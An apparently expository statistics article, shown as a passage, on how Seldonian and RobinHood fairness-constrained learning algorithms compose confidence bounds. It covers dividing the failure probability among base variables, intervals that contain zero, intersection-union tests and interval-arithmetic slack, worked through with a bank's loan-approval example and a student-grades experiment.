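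The union bound holds even when errors in different leaves, or at the two ends of one interval, are dependent. The two ends of the women's interval can never fail together, since the true rate can't be both above 0.407 and below 0.313. The false positive rate and the approval rate for women come from overlapping records, so their errors tend to occur together. Independence would barely improve the guarantee, since four independent ends would all hold with probability 0.9875⁴, or 0.9509, instead of the 0.95 that the union bound guarantees. Independence does matter within a leaf, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the 1,000 women's records to be independent.

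A leaf's interval can also miss the true value without making the bound at the root wrong. If the true rate for women were 0.42, it would lie above their interval. But if the true rate for men were 0.40, the gap would be 0.02, well under the bound of 0.114.

The pseudocode in the RobinHood appendix doesn't quite match its proof. With two base variables, the proof assumes that each interval contains its true value with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The pseudocode puts δ/2 into Hoeffding's one-sided formula and uses the resulting half-width in both directions. Each end fails with probability at most δ/2, so at least one end of an interval can fail with probability up to δ, and the proof supports only 1 − 2δ confidence for the whole formula. Dividing δ among the four ends, as in the bank's example, fixes this.

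Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, use the same kind of proof for a different purpose. They estimate the probability of an outcome under an intervention from records in which the treatment wasn't assigned at random. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of borrowers would repay if it sent everyone a reminder letter, but it has sent letters mainly to people with small loans. If loan size is the only thing that influences both letters and repayment, the answer is the share of small loans times the repayment rate among small borrowers who got a letter, plus the same product for large loans. Vovk and Wang put a Hoeffding interval around each probability, divide δ among the intervals, and combine them by induction on the height of the tree, again working from the leaves to the root.

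Vovk and Wang's product rule is simpler than the one in the table. It says that for two probabilities, the half-width of the product is at most the sum of the two half-widths. The resulting formula fits on one line but can be much looser. Suppose 3,000 of 4,000 borrowers have small loans. Of the 1,500 borrowers with small loans who got a letter, 90 percent repaid, and of the 100 with large loans who got one, 80 percent did. The estimate is 0.875. At δ = 0.05, Vovk and Wang's formula gives a range from 0.63 to 1, while the four-product rule gives 0.77 to 0.99 from the same leaf intervals. Most of the difference comes from the borrowers with large loans. The interval for their repayment rate has a half-width of 0.15 because only 100 of them got a letter, and the simpler rule adds all of it even though they are only a quarter of all borrowers.

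### When the denominator's interval contains zero

Division is the one basic operation that can turn finite intervals into an infinite one. Hickey and colleagues give the example of 1 divided by a number in [−1, 1]. A denominator just above zero gives a very large positive result, and a denominator just below zero gives a very large negative one, so the possible values are everything from 1 upward and everything from −1 downward. The smallest single interval that contains both ranges is the whole number line.

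In this case, Metevier and colleagues' proof assigns the whole line, from −∞ to ∞, but their Bound function returns NaN ("not a number"). If the formula is a single ratio, the algorithm rejects the model either way, because neither NaN nor ∞ is less than or equal to zero. In a longer formula NaN is riskier. Python's built-in max(0.5, NaN) returns 0.5, so a later step could drop the NaN and leave an unjustified finite bound. The Seldonian Toolkit avoids this by replacing an undefined lower end with −∞ and an undefined upper end with ∞, which are always valid bounds but carry no information.

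An approval rate can't be negative, but Hoeffding's inequality can give it a negative lower bound, because that bound is the estimate minus the half-width. Suppose the bank's records include 50 applicants from a small minority and the model approves 10 of them. The rate is 0.20 and the half-width, again with an error probability of 0.0125 for each end, is 0.209, so the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.409. Because this interval contains zero, dividing the men's rate by it gives no finite bound in either direction.

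The interval reaches zero when the half-width is at least as large as the estimated rate, which happens when n is at most ln(1/0.0125) / (2 × rate²). This threshold is 13 people for a rate of 0.40, 876 for a rate of 0.05, and about 21,900 for a rate of 0.01. Small groups therefore cause infinite bounds, and so do rare outcomes in groups that look large. A user who conditions on several columns at once, such as sex and race, can quickly have both problems.

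A rate can't be negative, so cutting its interval off at zero is always safe, and doing so sometimes changes whether a model passes. Suppose a branch of the bank has records of 50 men, 5 of them approved, and 1,000 women, 400 of them approved. The bank's original constraint requires women's approval rate to be at least 80 percent of men's. The men's interval runs from −0.109 to 0.309, so the ratio has no finite lower bound and the algorithm rejects the model. If the men's interval starts at zero instead, the lower bound on the ratio is the women's lower bound of 0.353 divided by the men's upper bound of 0.309. The ratio then lies between 1.14 and ∞, and the model passes. The proof in the RobinHood appendix covers this case, giving the inverse of an interval from 0 to u a range from 1/u to ∞, but the printed Bound function returns NaN whenever the interval contains zero, even as its lower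 end.

Treatment equality, another fairness definition in the same appendix, shows how awkward division can become. It compares the two groups' ratios of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals:

|FN(women)/FP(women) − FN(men)/FP(men)| − ε.

FN is the share of a group that the model refuses even though they would repay, and FP is the share it approves even though they would not. The formula has four base variables and needs both ends of each interval, so each end is allotted a failure probability of 0.05/8, and the half-width for 1,000 women is 0.050. If the model wrongly approves fewer than 5 percent of the women, the interval for their FP, which is a denominator in the formula, includes zero and the composed bound is infinite. A more accurate model wrongly approves fewer people, so improving the model can make a finite bound infinite.

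More data fixes the problem as long as the true denominator is positive. The denominator's interval narrows around the true value until it no longer includes zero, and from then on the bound is finite. Metevier and colleagues rely on this when they prove that RobinHood will eventually return a model if an acceptable one exists. The proof requires g to be continuous in the base variables, and they note that division meets this requirement only when the denominator is positive. If the model never approves anyone in a group, a ratio with that group's approval rate as its denominator is undefined, no matter how much data is collected.

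Vovk and Wang leave division out of their theorems and remark that their methods have serious difficulty with causal effects expressed as ratios. Even without division, they get an infinite half-width when a subgroup contains nobody who received the treatment. In the letter example, this would happen if no large borrower had ever received a letter. The exact interval rules would give a narrower interval, because a repayment rate lies between 0 and 1 even when there is no data on it. If large loans made up only 1 percent of the total, the missing rate could change the answer by at most about 0.01.

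## Dividing the failure probability among the base variables

The bank gave each of its four interval ends a failure probability of 0.0125. By the union bound, the chance that at least one end misses is at most the sum of these shares, δ = 0.05. Across 1,000 complete sets of safety data, the upper end of the men's interval would be too low in at most 12.5 sets on average, and the same limit applies to misses at each of the other three ends. On average, then, at most 50 sets would contain a miss, and fewer if some sets contained several.

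The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than δ, but how δ is divided affects the half-widths and therefore which models pass. The effect is fairly small because Hoeffding's formula depends on a share only through the square root of its logarithm. For the 1,000 women, the half-width is 0.043 with a share of 0.025, 0.047 with half that share, and 0.050 with a quarter of it.

### Equal shares or halving at each operator

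Metevier and colleagues divide δ equally among the d base variables in a formula, so each variable gets δ/d regardless of its position in the parse tree.

An algorithm can also divide δ by starting with all of it at the root of the tree and, at each operation with two inputs, passing half to each. FairSeldonian is a small Python library for experimenting with Seldonian algorithms for fair classification. Its *Variants* starts from this scheme and then improves on it. According to FairSeldonian's *Getting Started*, the library's formulas can contain true and false positives and negatives, the four arithmetic operations and the absolute value, but not a maximum or minimum.

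Halving makes the shares depend on how the user writes the formula. Python reads a + b + c + d as ((a + b) + c) + d, so d gets δ/2, c gets δ/4, and a and b get δ/8 each. If the user writes (a + b) + (c + d) instead, each variable gets δ/4. Both divisions are valid because the shares add up to δ.

Suppose each of the four variables is a rate estimated from 1,000 records. An upper bound on their sum needs only the upper end of each interval. The four half-widths add up to 0.187 with equal shares and 0.191 with the uneven shares, which is about 2 percent more. This difference grows as the formula gets longer, and is about 12 percent for a sum of ten rates. Equal shares are the best choice for a plain sum of rates with equal numbers of records, because moving a little failure probability from one variable to another widens the first interval more than it narrows the second.

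### Constants and repeated variables

Simple halving also gives a share of δ to constants, which don't need to be estimated. The demographic parity formula subtracts 0.15 at the root, so half of δ goes to that constant. That leaves δ/4 for each approval rate, or 0.00625 for each end of its interval, and the bank's upper bound on the gap rises from 0.114 to 0.119. FairSeldonian has a mode that corrects this by giving all of δ to the other side when one side is a constant.

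*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), which studies learning from preferences under a constraint set by a baseline, allocates the failure probability in the same way. When the algorithm has to estimate the baseline, half the total goes to the baseline's confidence intervals and half to the model's. When the bound on the baseline is deterministic, the whole total goes to the model's intervals.

A variable that appears several times needs only one interval, because reusing an interval doesn't add another chance of a miss. FairSeldonian gives the example of a variable A that appears three times, with shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8. A separate mode adds the shares and computes one interval for A with 7δ/8. Without this mode, the three intervals for A have the same center and differ only in width. Whenever either of the wider two misses the true value, the narrowest does too, so the shares of δ/4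 and δ/8 are wasted.

The formula A + (A + (A + B)) produces these shares, with the last δ/8 going to B. If both variables are rates estimated from 1,000 records, pooling reduces the total half-width from 0.191 to 0.169. Equal shares for A and B would give 0.172, which is slightly worse because A's half-width counts three times in the total. FairSeldonian says pooling should improve accuracy and produce more valid solutions, but it describes the gain as theoretical and reports no measurements.

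The disparate impact formula has both problems, since it contains a constant and uses each approval rate twice. Simple halving would give each appearance of a rate only δ/8. The bank's lower bound on the smaller ratio would then be 0.711, compared with 0.733 when the constant gets no share of δ and each rate has one interval.

Two variables with different names can also share an interval. In the reminder letter example, the share of borrowers with small loans and the share with large loans add up to 1, so an interval for one gives an interval for the other. Vovk and Wang use this to divide δ by three instead of four, which reduces each half-width by about 3 percent. The true positive rate and the false negative rate for the same group also add up to 1. A user who needs both can write the true positive rate as 1 minus the false negative rate, and software that recognizes repeated variables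 by name will then compute only one interval.

(One other FairSeldonian mode changes the search instead of the test. The search has to guess how wide the safety test's interval will be, and the original version simply doubles the half-width expected from the safety data. The new version adds the half-width expected from the safety data to the one expected from the candidate data. The two agree when the data sets are the same size. If the candidate data set is a quarter as large, the new version triples the half-width instead of doubling it. Neither version affects the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test.)

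### One end or both

Some formulas need only one end of each interval. The bank's original constraint function, 0.80 minus the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's, rises with the men's rate and falls with the women's. Its upper bound therefore uses only the upper end of the men's interval and the lower end of the women's. Errors in the other two ends don't affect this bound, so the bank can give each of the two ends it uses a failure probability of 0.025. This raises the lower bound on the ratio for its current model from 0.733 to 0.746, which is still below 0.80.

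Software can work out which ends of the confidence intervals it needs by starting at the root of the tree, where it needs the upper end, and moving down. A sum needs the same end from both inputs, while a difference needs the same end from its left input and the opposite end from its right. An absolute value can need both ends, and so can a product whose factors might be negative. If a variable appears in two places and the formula needs a different end in each, the software must compute both. According to UMass, an algorithm can do this automatically, and the Seldonian Toolkit uses a depth-first search of the tree.

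When only one end of each variable's confidence interval is needed, each end gets δ/d. When both ends of every interval are needed, equal shares give δ/(2d) per end, as in the bank's demographic parity test. For an absolute value, even that division is more cautious than necessary.

### Only the larger branch matters

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true approval rates for men and women, with intervals [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂]. The gap between the rates is the larger of p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. Interval arithmetic bounds the gap above by the larger of u₁ − l₂ and u₂ − l₁.

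Suppose the men's true rate is at least as high as the women's, so that the true gap is p₁ − p₂. The upper bound is the larger of two numbers, one of which is u₁ − l₂, so it can be too low only if p₁ − p₂ is greater than u₁ − l₂. That requires p₁ to be above u₁ or p₂ to be below l₂. Errors in the other two ends, l₁ and u₂, cannot make the bound too low. If the women's true rate is higher, the same argument applies with the groups swapped.

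The bank doesn't know which group has the higher true rate, but for any given model the answer doesn't depend on which safety data the bank happened to draw. Whichever group it is, only two ends can cause a wrong verdict. Each of those two can have a failure probability of δ/2, and since the bank can't tell which two, it uses δ/2 for all four. The four probabilities add up to 2δ, but the test still fails with probability at most δ. Requiring all the intervals to hold at once, as UMass does, is sufficient for the guarantee but stricter than necessary.

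For the bank, this reduces the sum of the half-widths from 0.074 to 0.068 and the upper bound on the gap from 0.114 to 0.108. The same reasoning applies to the smaller of the two ratios, because only the ratio that is truly smaller matters, and it raises the lower bound to 0.746. The model still fails, but to pass with the same sample rates it would need records for about 2,460 women and 7,390 men, down from 2,930 and 8,780. Equalized odds adds two absolute differences, so only four of its eight interval ends matter, and each can have δ/4 instead of δ/8.

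Thomas and colleagues could have used this argument in their 2019 regression algorithm, which splits δ equally between the two directions of a difference. A given model can break the constraint in only one direction, so each test could have used all of δ. At δ = 0.05, that would have made the half-width from Hoeffding's inequality about 10 percent smaller.

This kind of test is called an intersection-union test. Roger Berger described it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), using the example of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at level α, the acceptable chance of passing a property that falls short, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. If the fabric is unacceptable, at least one property falls short of its standard, and the buyer can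 accept the fabric only if that property passes its test, which happens with probability at most α. The buyer therefore doesn't need to divide α among the nine tests, whether or not their results are correlated.

Demographic parity works the same way, with two standards. The men's rate may exceed the women's by at most 0.15, and vice versa. The bank tests each standard with the full δ, which it divides between the two confidence-interval endpoints that the test uses.

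The name comes from set theory. The unacceptable cases form a union because failing any one standard makes a case unacceptable, and the results that lead to acceptance form an intersection because every test has to pass. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), a blog exchange between the two statisticians, Berger warns against confusing the method with the union-intersection test, in which the individual tests need levels below α to keep the overall level at α.

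The same difference applies to "and" and "or" in a constraint formula. Suppose a lender will accept a model if its false positive rate or its false negative rate is at most 0.10. The constraint function is the smaller of the two rates minus 0.10. If both true rates are 0.11, the model is unacceptable, but it could pass because the upper end of either rate's confidence interval is too low, so with "or" the lender has to divide δ between the two intervals.

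### When a one-sided margin is enough

RobinHood's pseudocode computes a one-sided half-width for each of the d base variables, using a failure probability of δ/d, but applies it both above and below the estimate. Each end of an interval can fail with probability up to δ/d, so the total failure probability can be up to 2δ. This is usually harmless in practice.

If the formula always rises or always falls as each variable increases, only one end of each variable's confidence interval matters, and the d relevant shares add up to δ. The same is true of demographic parity, by the argument about the larger branch, and of predictive equality, equal opportunity, equalized odds and treatment equality, the fairness definitions in the same appendix. Each limits one or more absolute differences, and once the direction of every true difference is fixed, only one end of each variable's interval can cause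 a wrong verdict. Metevier and colleagues' stated guarantee therefore holds for these formulas with the margins they print.

The failure probability can double when errors at both ends of the same interval could let the same unacceptable model through. This happens if a constraint keeps a quantity away from a value, as in

`abs(PR - 0.5) >= 0.001`

A model with a true approval rate of exactly 0.5 breaks this constraint, but an error in either direction can let it pass, by putting its interval entirely above 0.501 or entirely below 0.499. The printed method gives each end the full 0.05 because there is only one base variable. With 1,000 records and the t formula, the model would pass about 8 percent of the time. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would pass about 1 percent of the time, because the interval is much wider than this model requires. A simulation using Hoeffding's inequality might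 therefore not reveal the mistake.

Few safety constraints look like this, since most keep a quantity close to a target or on one side of a limit. Software that accepts any formula should still handle such constraints, either by giving each end of each interval a failure probability of δ/(2d) or by checking which ends can cause a wrong verdict.

### The best unequal split

The bank has three times as many records for men as for women, so the women's interval is wider. Moving some of δ from the men to the women narrows the wider interval and widens the narrower one. The sum of the half-widths is smallest when a further small transfer would change both by the same amount. Writing s for the share of one end and n for the number of records in its group, this happens when

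s √(n ln(1/s))

is the same for both groups. With four separate shares adding up to 0.05, the solution is about 0.009 for each of the men's ends and 0.016 for each of the women's.

This reduces the sum of the half-widths by only about half a percent, from 0.0738 to 0.0735. The next table compares the different divisions of δ for the bank's demographic parity test.

| Division of δ = 0.05 | Each end, men | Each end, women | Sum of half-widths | Upper bound on the gap |
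|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving at each operator, with a share for the constant | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.0795 | 0.1195 |
| Equal shares for four ends | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0738 | 0.1138 |
| Best unequal shares for four ends | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.0735 | 0.1135 |
| Equal shares, counting only the larger branch | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0677 | 0.1077 |
| Best unequal shares, counting only the larger branch | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.0674 | 0.1074 |

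Recognizing that only one branch matters reduces the sum of the half-widths by about 8 percent and the upper bound on the gap by about 5 percent, far more than the best unequal split does.

Unequal shares help more when the groups differ more in size. With 3,900 men and 100 women, the best split would narrow the sum by about 4 percent. No split could narrow it by more than about 8 percent in this test, because each end would get at most twice its equal share. For most formulas, a designer can use equal shares and lose very little.

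### Fixing the shares before the test

The bank must choose the shares without looking at the results in the safety data. Each division of δ gives a valid test by itself, but trying several and keeping one that the model passes under gives an unacceptable model extra chances to pass.

Dividing δ after seeing the results can nearly double the failure probability, even when the same division would have been valid if chosen in advance. Suppose the lender who accepts either a low false positive rate or a low false negative rate gives all of δ = 0.05 to whichever rate looks better. The other rate gets no share, so its upper bound is infinite, but the smaller of the two bounds is still finite. The model therefore passes if either rate passes a test at δ = 0.05. Suppose also that both true rates are barely above the limit and that each test passes such a rate 5 percent of the time. The errors are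 independent because the two rates come from different applicants, those who would default and those who would repay, so the model passes with probability 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975.

The bank may use the candidate data to choose the shares, since those data are separate from the safety data. It may also use the group sizes in the safety data, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to 1,000 women whether or not the bank knew beforehand that there would be 1,000, as long as the outcomes are still independent. The best split for the bank's gap under Hoeffding's inequality depends only on those sizes, so the bank can compute it from the safety data. With the t formula, the best split also depends on how much the outcomes vary, which the bank would have to estimate from the candidate data.

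### Several constraints, each with its own δ

A user can also enter more than one behavioral constraint. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, for example, trains a linear model under two constraints. Each constraint has its own δ, which the algorithm divides among the base variables in that constraint's formula. The algorithm doesn't divide a failure probability between the constraints, even when they use the same base variables and safety data.

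Suppose the bank sets δ = 0.05 for demographic parity and δ = 0.01 for disparate impact, and returns a model only if both tests pass. The probability of returning a model that violates demographic parity is then at most 0.05, and for disparate impact it is at most 0.01. By the union bound, the probability of returning a model that violates at least one of them is at most 0.06.

Berger's argument lowers this to 0.05. The search fixes the model before the safety test starts, and a model that breaks a constraint still has to pass that constraint's own test. The joint failure probability is therefore at most the largest δ among the constraints, however many there are.

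The joint guarantee covers only constraints that the algorithm tests together. In the Seldonian Toolkit's student example, the five fairness definitions are tested in separate runs, each with δ = 0.05. A model that passes the demographic parity test may still violate equal opportunity, because that run did not test for it.

A user can exploit the joint guarantee when the software doesn't recognize that only the larger branch of an absolute value matters. Instead of one demographic parity constraint, the bank could enter two:

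`(PR | [M]) - (PR | [F]) <= 0.15`

`(PR | [F]) - (PR | [M]) <= 0.15`

With δ = 0.05 for each, the joint failure probability is still at most 0.05. Each formula uses only one end of each rate's interval, so software that divides the failure probability only among the ends it needs would assign 0.025 to each. The bank would then get the tighter bound of 0.108 on the gap without changing the code.

Extra constraints make it harder for good models to pass, which raises what Berger calls the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting an acceptable product. If an acceptable model had a 90 percent chance of passing each of nine independent tests, it would pass all nine only 39 percent of the time. But Berger also shows that the chance of accepting a bad product can be arbitrarily close to α when the product barely misses one standard and easily meets the others. The bank therefore can't relax the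 individual values of δ just because it has many constraints.

If the bank instead tried five models on the same safety data and returned any that passed, each unacceptable model could pass by luck. With δ = 0.05 for each test, the probability of returning an unacceptable model could be as high as 0.25. To keep it at or below 0.05, the bank would have to choose the five models in advance and test each one with δ = 0.01.

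## How much caution the method adds

The probability that the composed bound is too low is at most δ, and usually far smaller in practice. Statisticians call such a bound conservative. A conservative bound doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it makes the algorithm reject some models that meet the constraint.

Suppose a model's true approval rates are 0.40 for men and 0.32 for women. The gap of 0.08 is well below the bank's demographic parity limit of 0.15. With 3,000 men and 1,000 women in the safety data, this model passes the composed test only about 41 percent of the time. If the bank applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gap, the model would pass about 88 percent of the time at the same δ.

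### The loan gap, bounded directly

Hoeffding's inequality also covers sums of independent terms with different ranges, and the gap between two sample rates is such a sum. Each approved man adds 1/3,000 to it, each approved woman subtracts 1/1,000, and refused applicants leave it unchanged. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each direction, the half-width is

√((1/3000 + 1/1000) × ln(1/0.025) / 2) = 0.050.

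The composed half-width for the same gap is 0.074, which is 49 percent wider than the direct one. Half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of records, so the composed test needs about 2.2 times as much data to match the direct one. For the bank, that means about 6,650 men and 2,220 women.

Dividing δ between the two rates causes the smaller part of the excess. Each end gets 0.0125 instead of 0.025, which widens the intervals by 9 percent. Adding the half-widths causes the larger part, widening the interval for the difference by a further 37 percent. At 0.025 per end, the half-widths are 0.025 for men and 0.043 for women. Interval arithmetic adds them to get 0.068, while the direct bound takes the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.025² + 0.043²), to get 0.050.

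Adding the two half-widths allows for the worst case, in which the men's sample rate is too high by its full half-width and the women's is too low by its full half-width. The men and women are different people, so their errors are independent, and two such errors rarely occur together. If each has a probability of 0.0125, both occur with a probability of about 0.00016.

Adding error bars is a natural mistake, even for scientists. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which scientists looked at pairs of results with error bars of ±1.0. Most of them took overlapping bars to mean that two methods were statistically equivalent. If the errors are independent, the error bar on the difference is ±1.41 rather than the ±2.0 obtained by adding, so two results can have overlapping bars and still differ significantly.

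*Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2014) measures both effects for readers of medical papers who want the difference between two published estimates when the paper gives an interval for each but not the correlation between their errors. For two equally precise estimates at 95 percent confidence, the interval for the difference is 12.5 percent narrower if the reader does not divide the failure probability between them. It is 38 percent narrower in all if the reader can also assume that the errors are uncorrelated. With the t formula, the bank's figures are almost the same, at 13 and 36 percent.

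In their example, 39.2 percent of older men with an intermediate life expectancy had taken a prostate cancer screening test, against 30.7 percent of those with a low one. The composed interval for the difference of 8.5 points runs from −0.9 to 17.9, so it doesn't rule out a difference of zero. With uncorrelated errors, the direct interval runs from 2.6 to 14.4, which does. (The paper prints 3.8 to 13.2, apparently because it used 1.7 instead of 2.5 as the standard error for the second group.)

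The extra width keeps a composed bound valid however the errors are related. For example, the true positive rate and the false negative rate for women always add up to 1, so if the estimate of one is 0.05 too high, the estimate of the other is 0.05 too low, and the difference between them is off by 0.10. Adding the half-widths gives exactly the right bound here, while the right-triangle rule would give one that is too narrow. Software that accepts any formula would have to work out which base variables are independent before it could use the right-triangle rule.

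Other papers have knowingly accepted the same extra caution. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes a program that watches a lender's decisions and estimates the difference between two groups' average credit scores. The program subtracts one group's interval from the other's, allowing each interval a failure probability of δ/2. The paper uses the union bound for simplicity and notes that Hoeffding's inequality would give tighter estimates because the groups are independent. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) also describes combining separate intervals with a union bound, and notes that they are valid for any sample size but may be more conservative.

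### The other sources of caution

Composition accounts for only part of the caution in the bank's test. The next table starts from the composed half-width and removes one source of caution at a time.

| Bound on the bank's gap | Half-width | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Composed, 0.0125 for each of four ends | 0.0738 | |
| δ not divided between the two rates | 0.0677 | factor of 1.09 |
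| Half-widths combined as in a right triangle | 0.0496 | factor of 1.37 |
| Normal approximation in place of Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0345 | factor of 1.44 |
| Full δ for each direction of the gap | 0.0290 | factor of 1.19 |

The last step is valid because a given model can break the limit in only one direction. From top to bottom, the half-width falls by a factor of 2.5, so the first test needs about 6.5 times as much data as the last. The factor of 6.5 is the product of 2.2 for composition, 2.1 for Hoeffding's inequality and 1.4 for the two directions.

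Hoeffding's inequality adds more caution when outcomes are rare, because it uses the range of the observations and ignores their spread. For a rate of 0.50, its one-sided interval at δ = 0.05 is about 1.5 times as wide as the one from the t formula. For a rate of 0.05, it is 3.4 times as wide, so it needs nearly 12 times as much data to reach the same width. For a bank that seldom approves anyone, the choice of inequality would therefore add far more caution than composition would.

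Thomas and colleagues measured how much data this caution requires in an experiment that involved no composition. They generated artificial data on job applicants and limited the gap between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, with δ = 0.05. As in their other regression tests, they paired members of the two groups, so the gap was a single quantity with one estimate per pair. They ran 200 trials at each data size. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a model in more than half of the trials, while the version with the t formula needed about 10,000. The difference is this large because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest possible prediction errors, which are much bigger than the usual ones.

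### Formulas with more terms

The balance between dividing δ and adding half-widths shifts as formulas grow. Take a sum of k rates, each estimated from its own n records, for which the bank needs only an upper bound. Composition gives each rate δ/k and adds k equal half-widths:

k √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality applied to the whole sum gives

√k √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The composed half-width is therefore larger by a factor of √k × √(ln(k/δ)/ln(1/δ)). The first term comes from adding the half-widths, and the second comes from dividing δ by k. At δ = 0.05, the factors are as follows.

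| Terms in the sum | Factor from adding | Factor from dividing δ | Both together | Data needed, compared with a direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 2.42 | 5.9 times |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.33 | 4.21 | 18 times |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.59 | 15.93 | 254 times |

Splitting δ across a hundred intervals widens the bound by only 59 percent, while adding their half-widths makes it ten times as wide. The common fairness definitions have two or four base variables, so they fall in the first two rows. To limit the average rate of wrongful approvals across ten branches, a bank would need 18 times as much data with this method as with a direct bound on that average.

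These factors apply when the terms are equally precise. If one interval is much wider than the others, it accounts for most of the total however the half-widths are combined. With 3,900 men and 100 women, adding would widen the bank's bound by 15 percent instead of 37. A maximum avoids this widening because its upper bound is the largest of the individual upper bounds.

### When one quantity appears twice

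Interval arithmetic can also be too cautious about the arithmetic itself, apart from any statistics. In FairSeldonian, for example, users build rates out of true and false positives and negatives. Let TP be the share of women whom the model approves and who would repay, and FN the share whom it refuses although they would repay. The true positive rate is then

TP / (TP + FN).

Suppose TP lies in [0.3, 0.4] and FN in [0.1, 0.2], roughly the intervals that data from 1,000 women would give. The denominator, TP + FN, then lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Dividing the interval for TP by this one gives a lower end of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and an upper end of 0.4/0.4 = 1.0.

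Neither end of the computed interval is possible, because each is calculated with two different values of TP. The lower end, 0.5, has TP as 0.3 in the numerator and 0.4 in the denominator, and the upper end, 1, has the reverse. When TP has the same value in both places, the rate is between 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the computed interval is 2.5 times as wide as it needs to be.

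*Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) identifies the dependency problem as the main reason interval arithmetic overestimates ranges. The rules treat each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. The paper cites Moore's theorem that the computed range is exact if the function is continuous and every variable appears at most once. The result therefore depends on how the user writes the formula. *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings* (2025) gives an example in which two ways of writing one expression produce [−9, 0] and [−6, −2] from the same inputs.

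Collecting more data narrows the computed interval, but it remains wider than the true range. When TP is near 0.35 and FN is near 0.15, it stays about 2.4 times as wide, however narrow the intervals for TP and FN become. Making up for the extra width takes nearly six times as much data.

The Seldonian Engine avoids the problem for the true positive rate by treating that rate as a base variable. If 500 of the 1,000 women would repay and the model approves 350 of those 500, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0.64 to 0.76. This is narrower than even the exact range of 0.6 to 0.8, because the software estimates the rate directly instead of estimating two shares separately.

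### Repetition that costs nothing

The disparate impact formula takes the smaller of two ratios, and both approval rates appear in each ratio. This repetition loosens only the upper end of the resulting interval, and the safety test uses only the lower end. The lower end is exact for each ratio because each rate appears in it only once. It is also exact for the smaller of the two, because the lowest value the minimum can take is the lowest value either ratio can take. For the bank's current model, the lower end is 0.733, and some pair of approval rates within their confidence intervals produces that ratio.

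The other four definitions in the student experiment use each base variable once, so the arithmetic is exact for them too. Composition adds slack to these five constraints only by dividing δ and combining the worst errors.

A dependency can also hide behind two different names. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* changes the disparate impact constraint to match the definition in Fairlearn, another library for fair machine learning, by comparing men's rate with the rate for everybody:

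`min((PR | [M]) / (PR), (PR) / (PR | [M])) >= 0.9`

No name appears twice within either ratio, but the overall rate includes the men's rate, an overlap that software would miss if it detected repetition by comparing names. Suppose three quarters of the bank's applicants are men. The current model's overall rate is 0.39, and composition gives the smaller ratio a lower bound of 0.86, so the model fails. But the overall rate is 0.75 times the men's rate plus 0.25 times the women's, so the ratio of the overall rate to the men's is 0.75 plus a quarter of the women-to-men ratio. The women-to-men ratio is at least 0.733, so the overall rate is at least 0.93 times the men's, and the model passes.

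### The student-grades experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested composed bounds for the five fairness definitions on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The models predicted whether a student would reach a grade average of 3.0, and the fairness definitions compared the predictions for men and women. The limits, each with δ = 0.05, were 0.8 for the disparate impact ratio, 0.15 for the demographic parity gap, 0.2 for both equal opportunity and predictive equality, and 0.35 for equalized odds.

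The experiment used 250 trials for each data size. Each trial drew a random training set, then a larger set from the remaining students to check whether the returned model met the constraint. The experiment measured the models' accuracy, the solution rate (how often the algorithm returned a model) and the failure rate (how often it returned one that broke the constraint).

The failure rate stayed below 5 percent for every definition and data size, with both Hoeffding's inequality and the t formula. The constraints were hard enough to matter, since ordinary classifiers usually violated them at all data sizes. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, also violated some of them, especially when trained on little data. The Seldonian versions had a low solution rate and sometimes low accuracy until they had enough data. Their accuracy was then comparable to the best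 of the others.

The composition rules make it possible to estimate how much data "enough" is for each definition. Suppose the safety data contain equal numbers of men and women, half of each group reach a grade average of 3.0, and the model is wrong about 30 percent of students of each kind. Suppose also that the sample rates for men and women are identical, which is the easiest case to pass. With δ divided equally among all the interval ends, the safety test needs about this many records:

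| Definition | Limit | Records needed, Hoeffding | Records needed, t formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | gap of 0.15 | 780 | 450 |
| Equal opportunity | gap of 0.20 | 880 | 430 |
| Predictive equality | gap of 0.20 | 880 | 430 |
| Equalized odds | sum of gaps of 0.35 | 1,330 | 700 |
| Disparate impact | ratio of 0.80 | 1,420 | 820 |

Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.7 to 2 times as much data as the t formula, far less than the factor of 30 in the artificial regression data. It is close to its best case for yes-or-no outcomes with rates near one half. Equal opportunity has a looser limit than demographic parity but doesn't need fewer records under Hoeffding's inequality, because only students who reached 3.0 count toward it.

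Real models rarely have identical rates, and even a moderate gap sharply increases the number of records needed. With a sample gap of 0.08, demographic parity would need about 3,600 records under Hoeffding's inequality and 2,000 under the t formula. This strongly favors searching for models with almost no gap, even though the user accepts a gap of 0.15.

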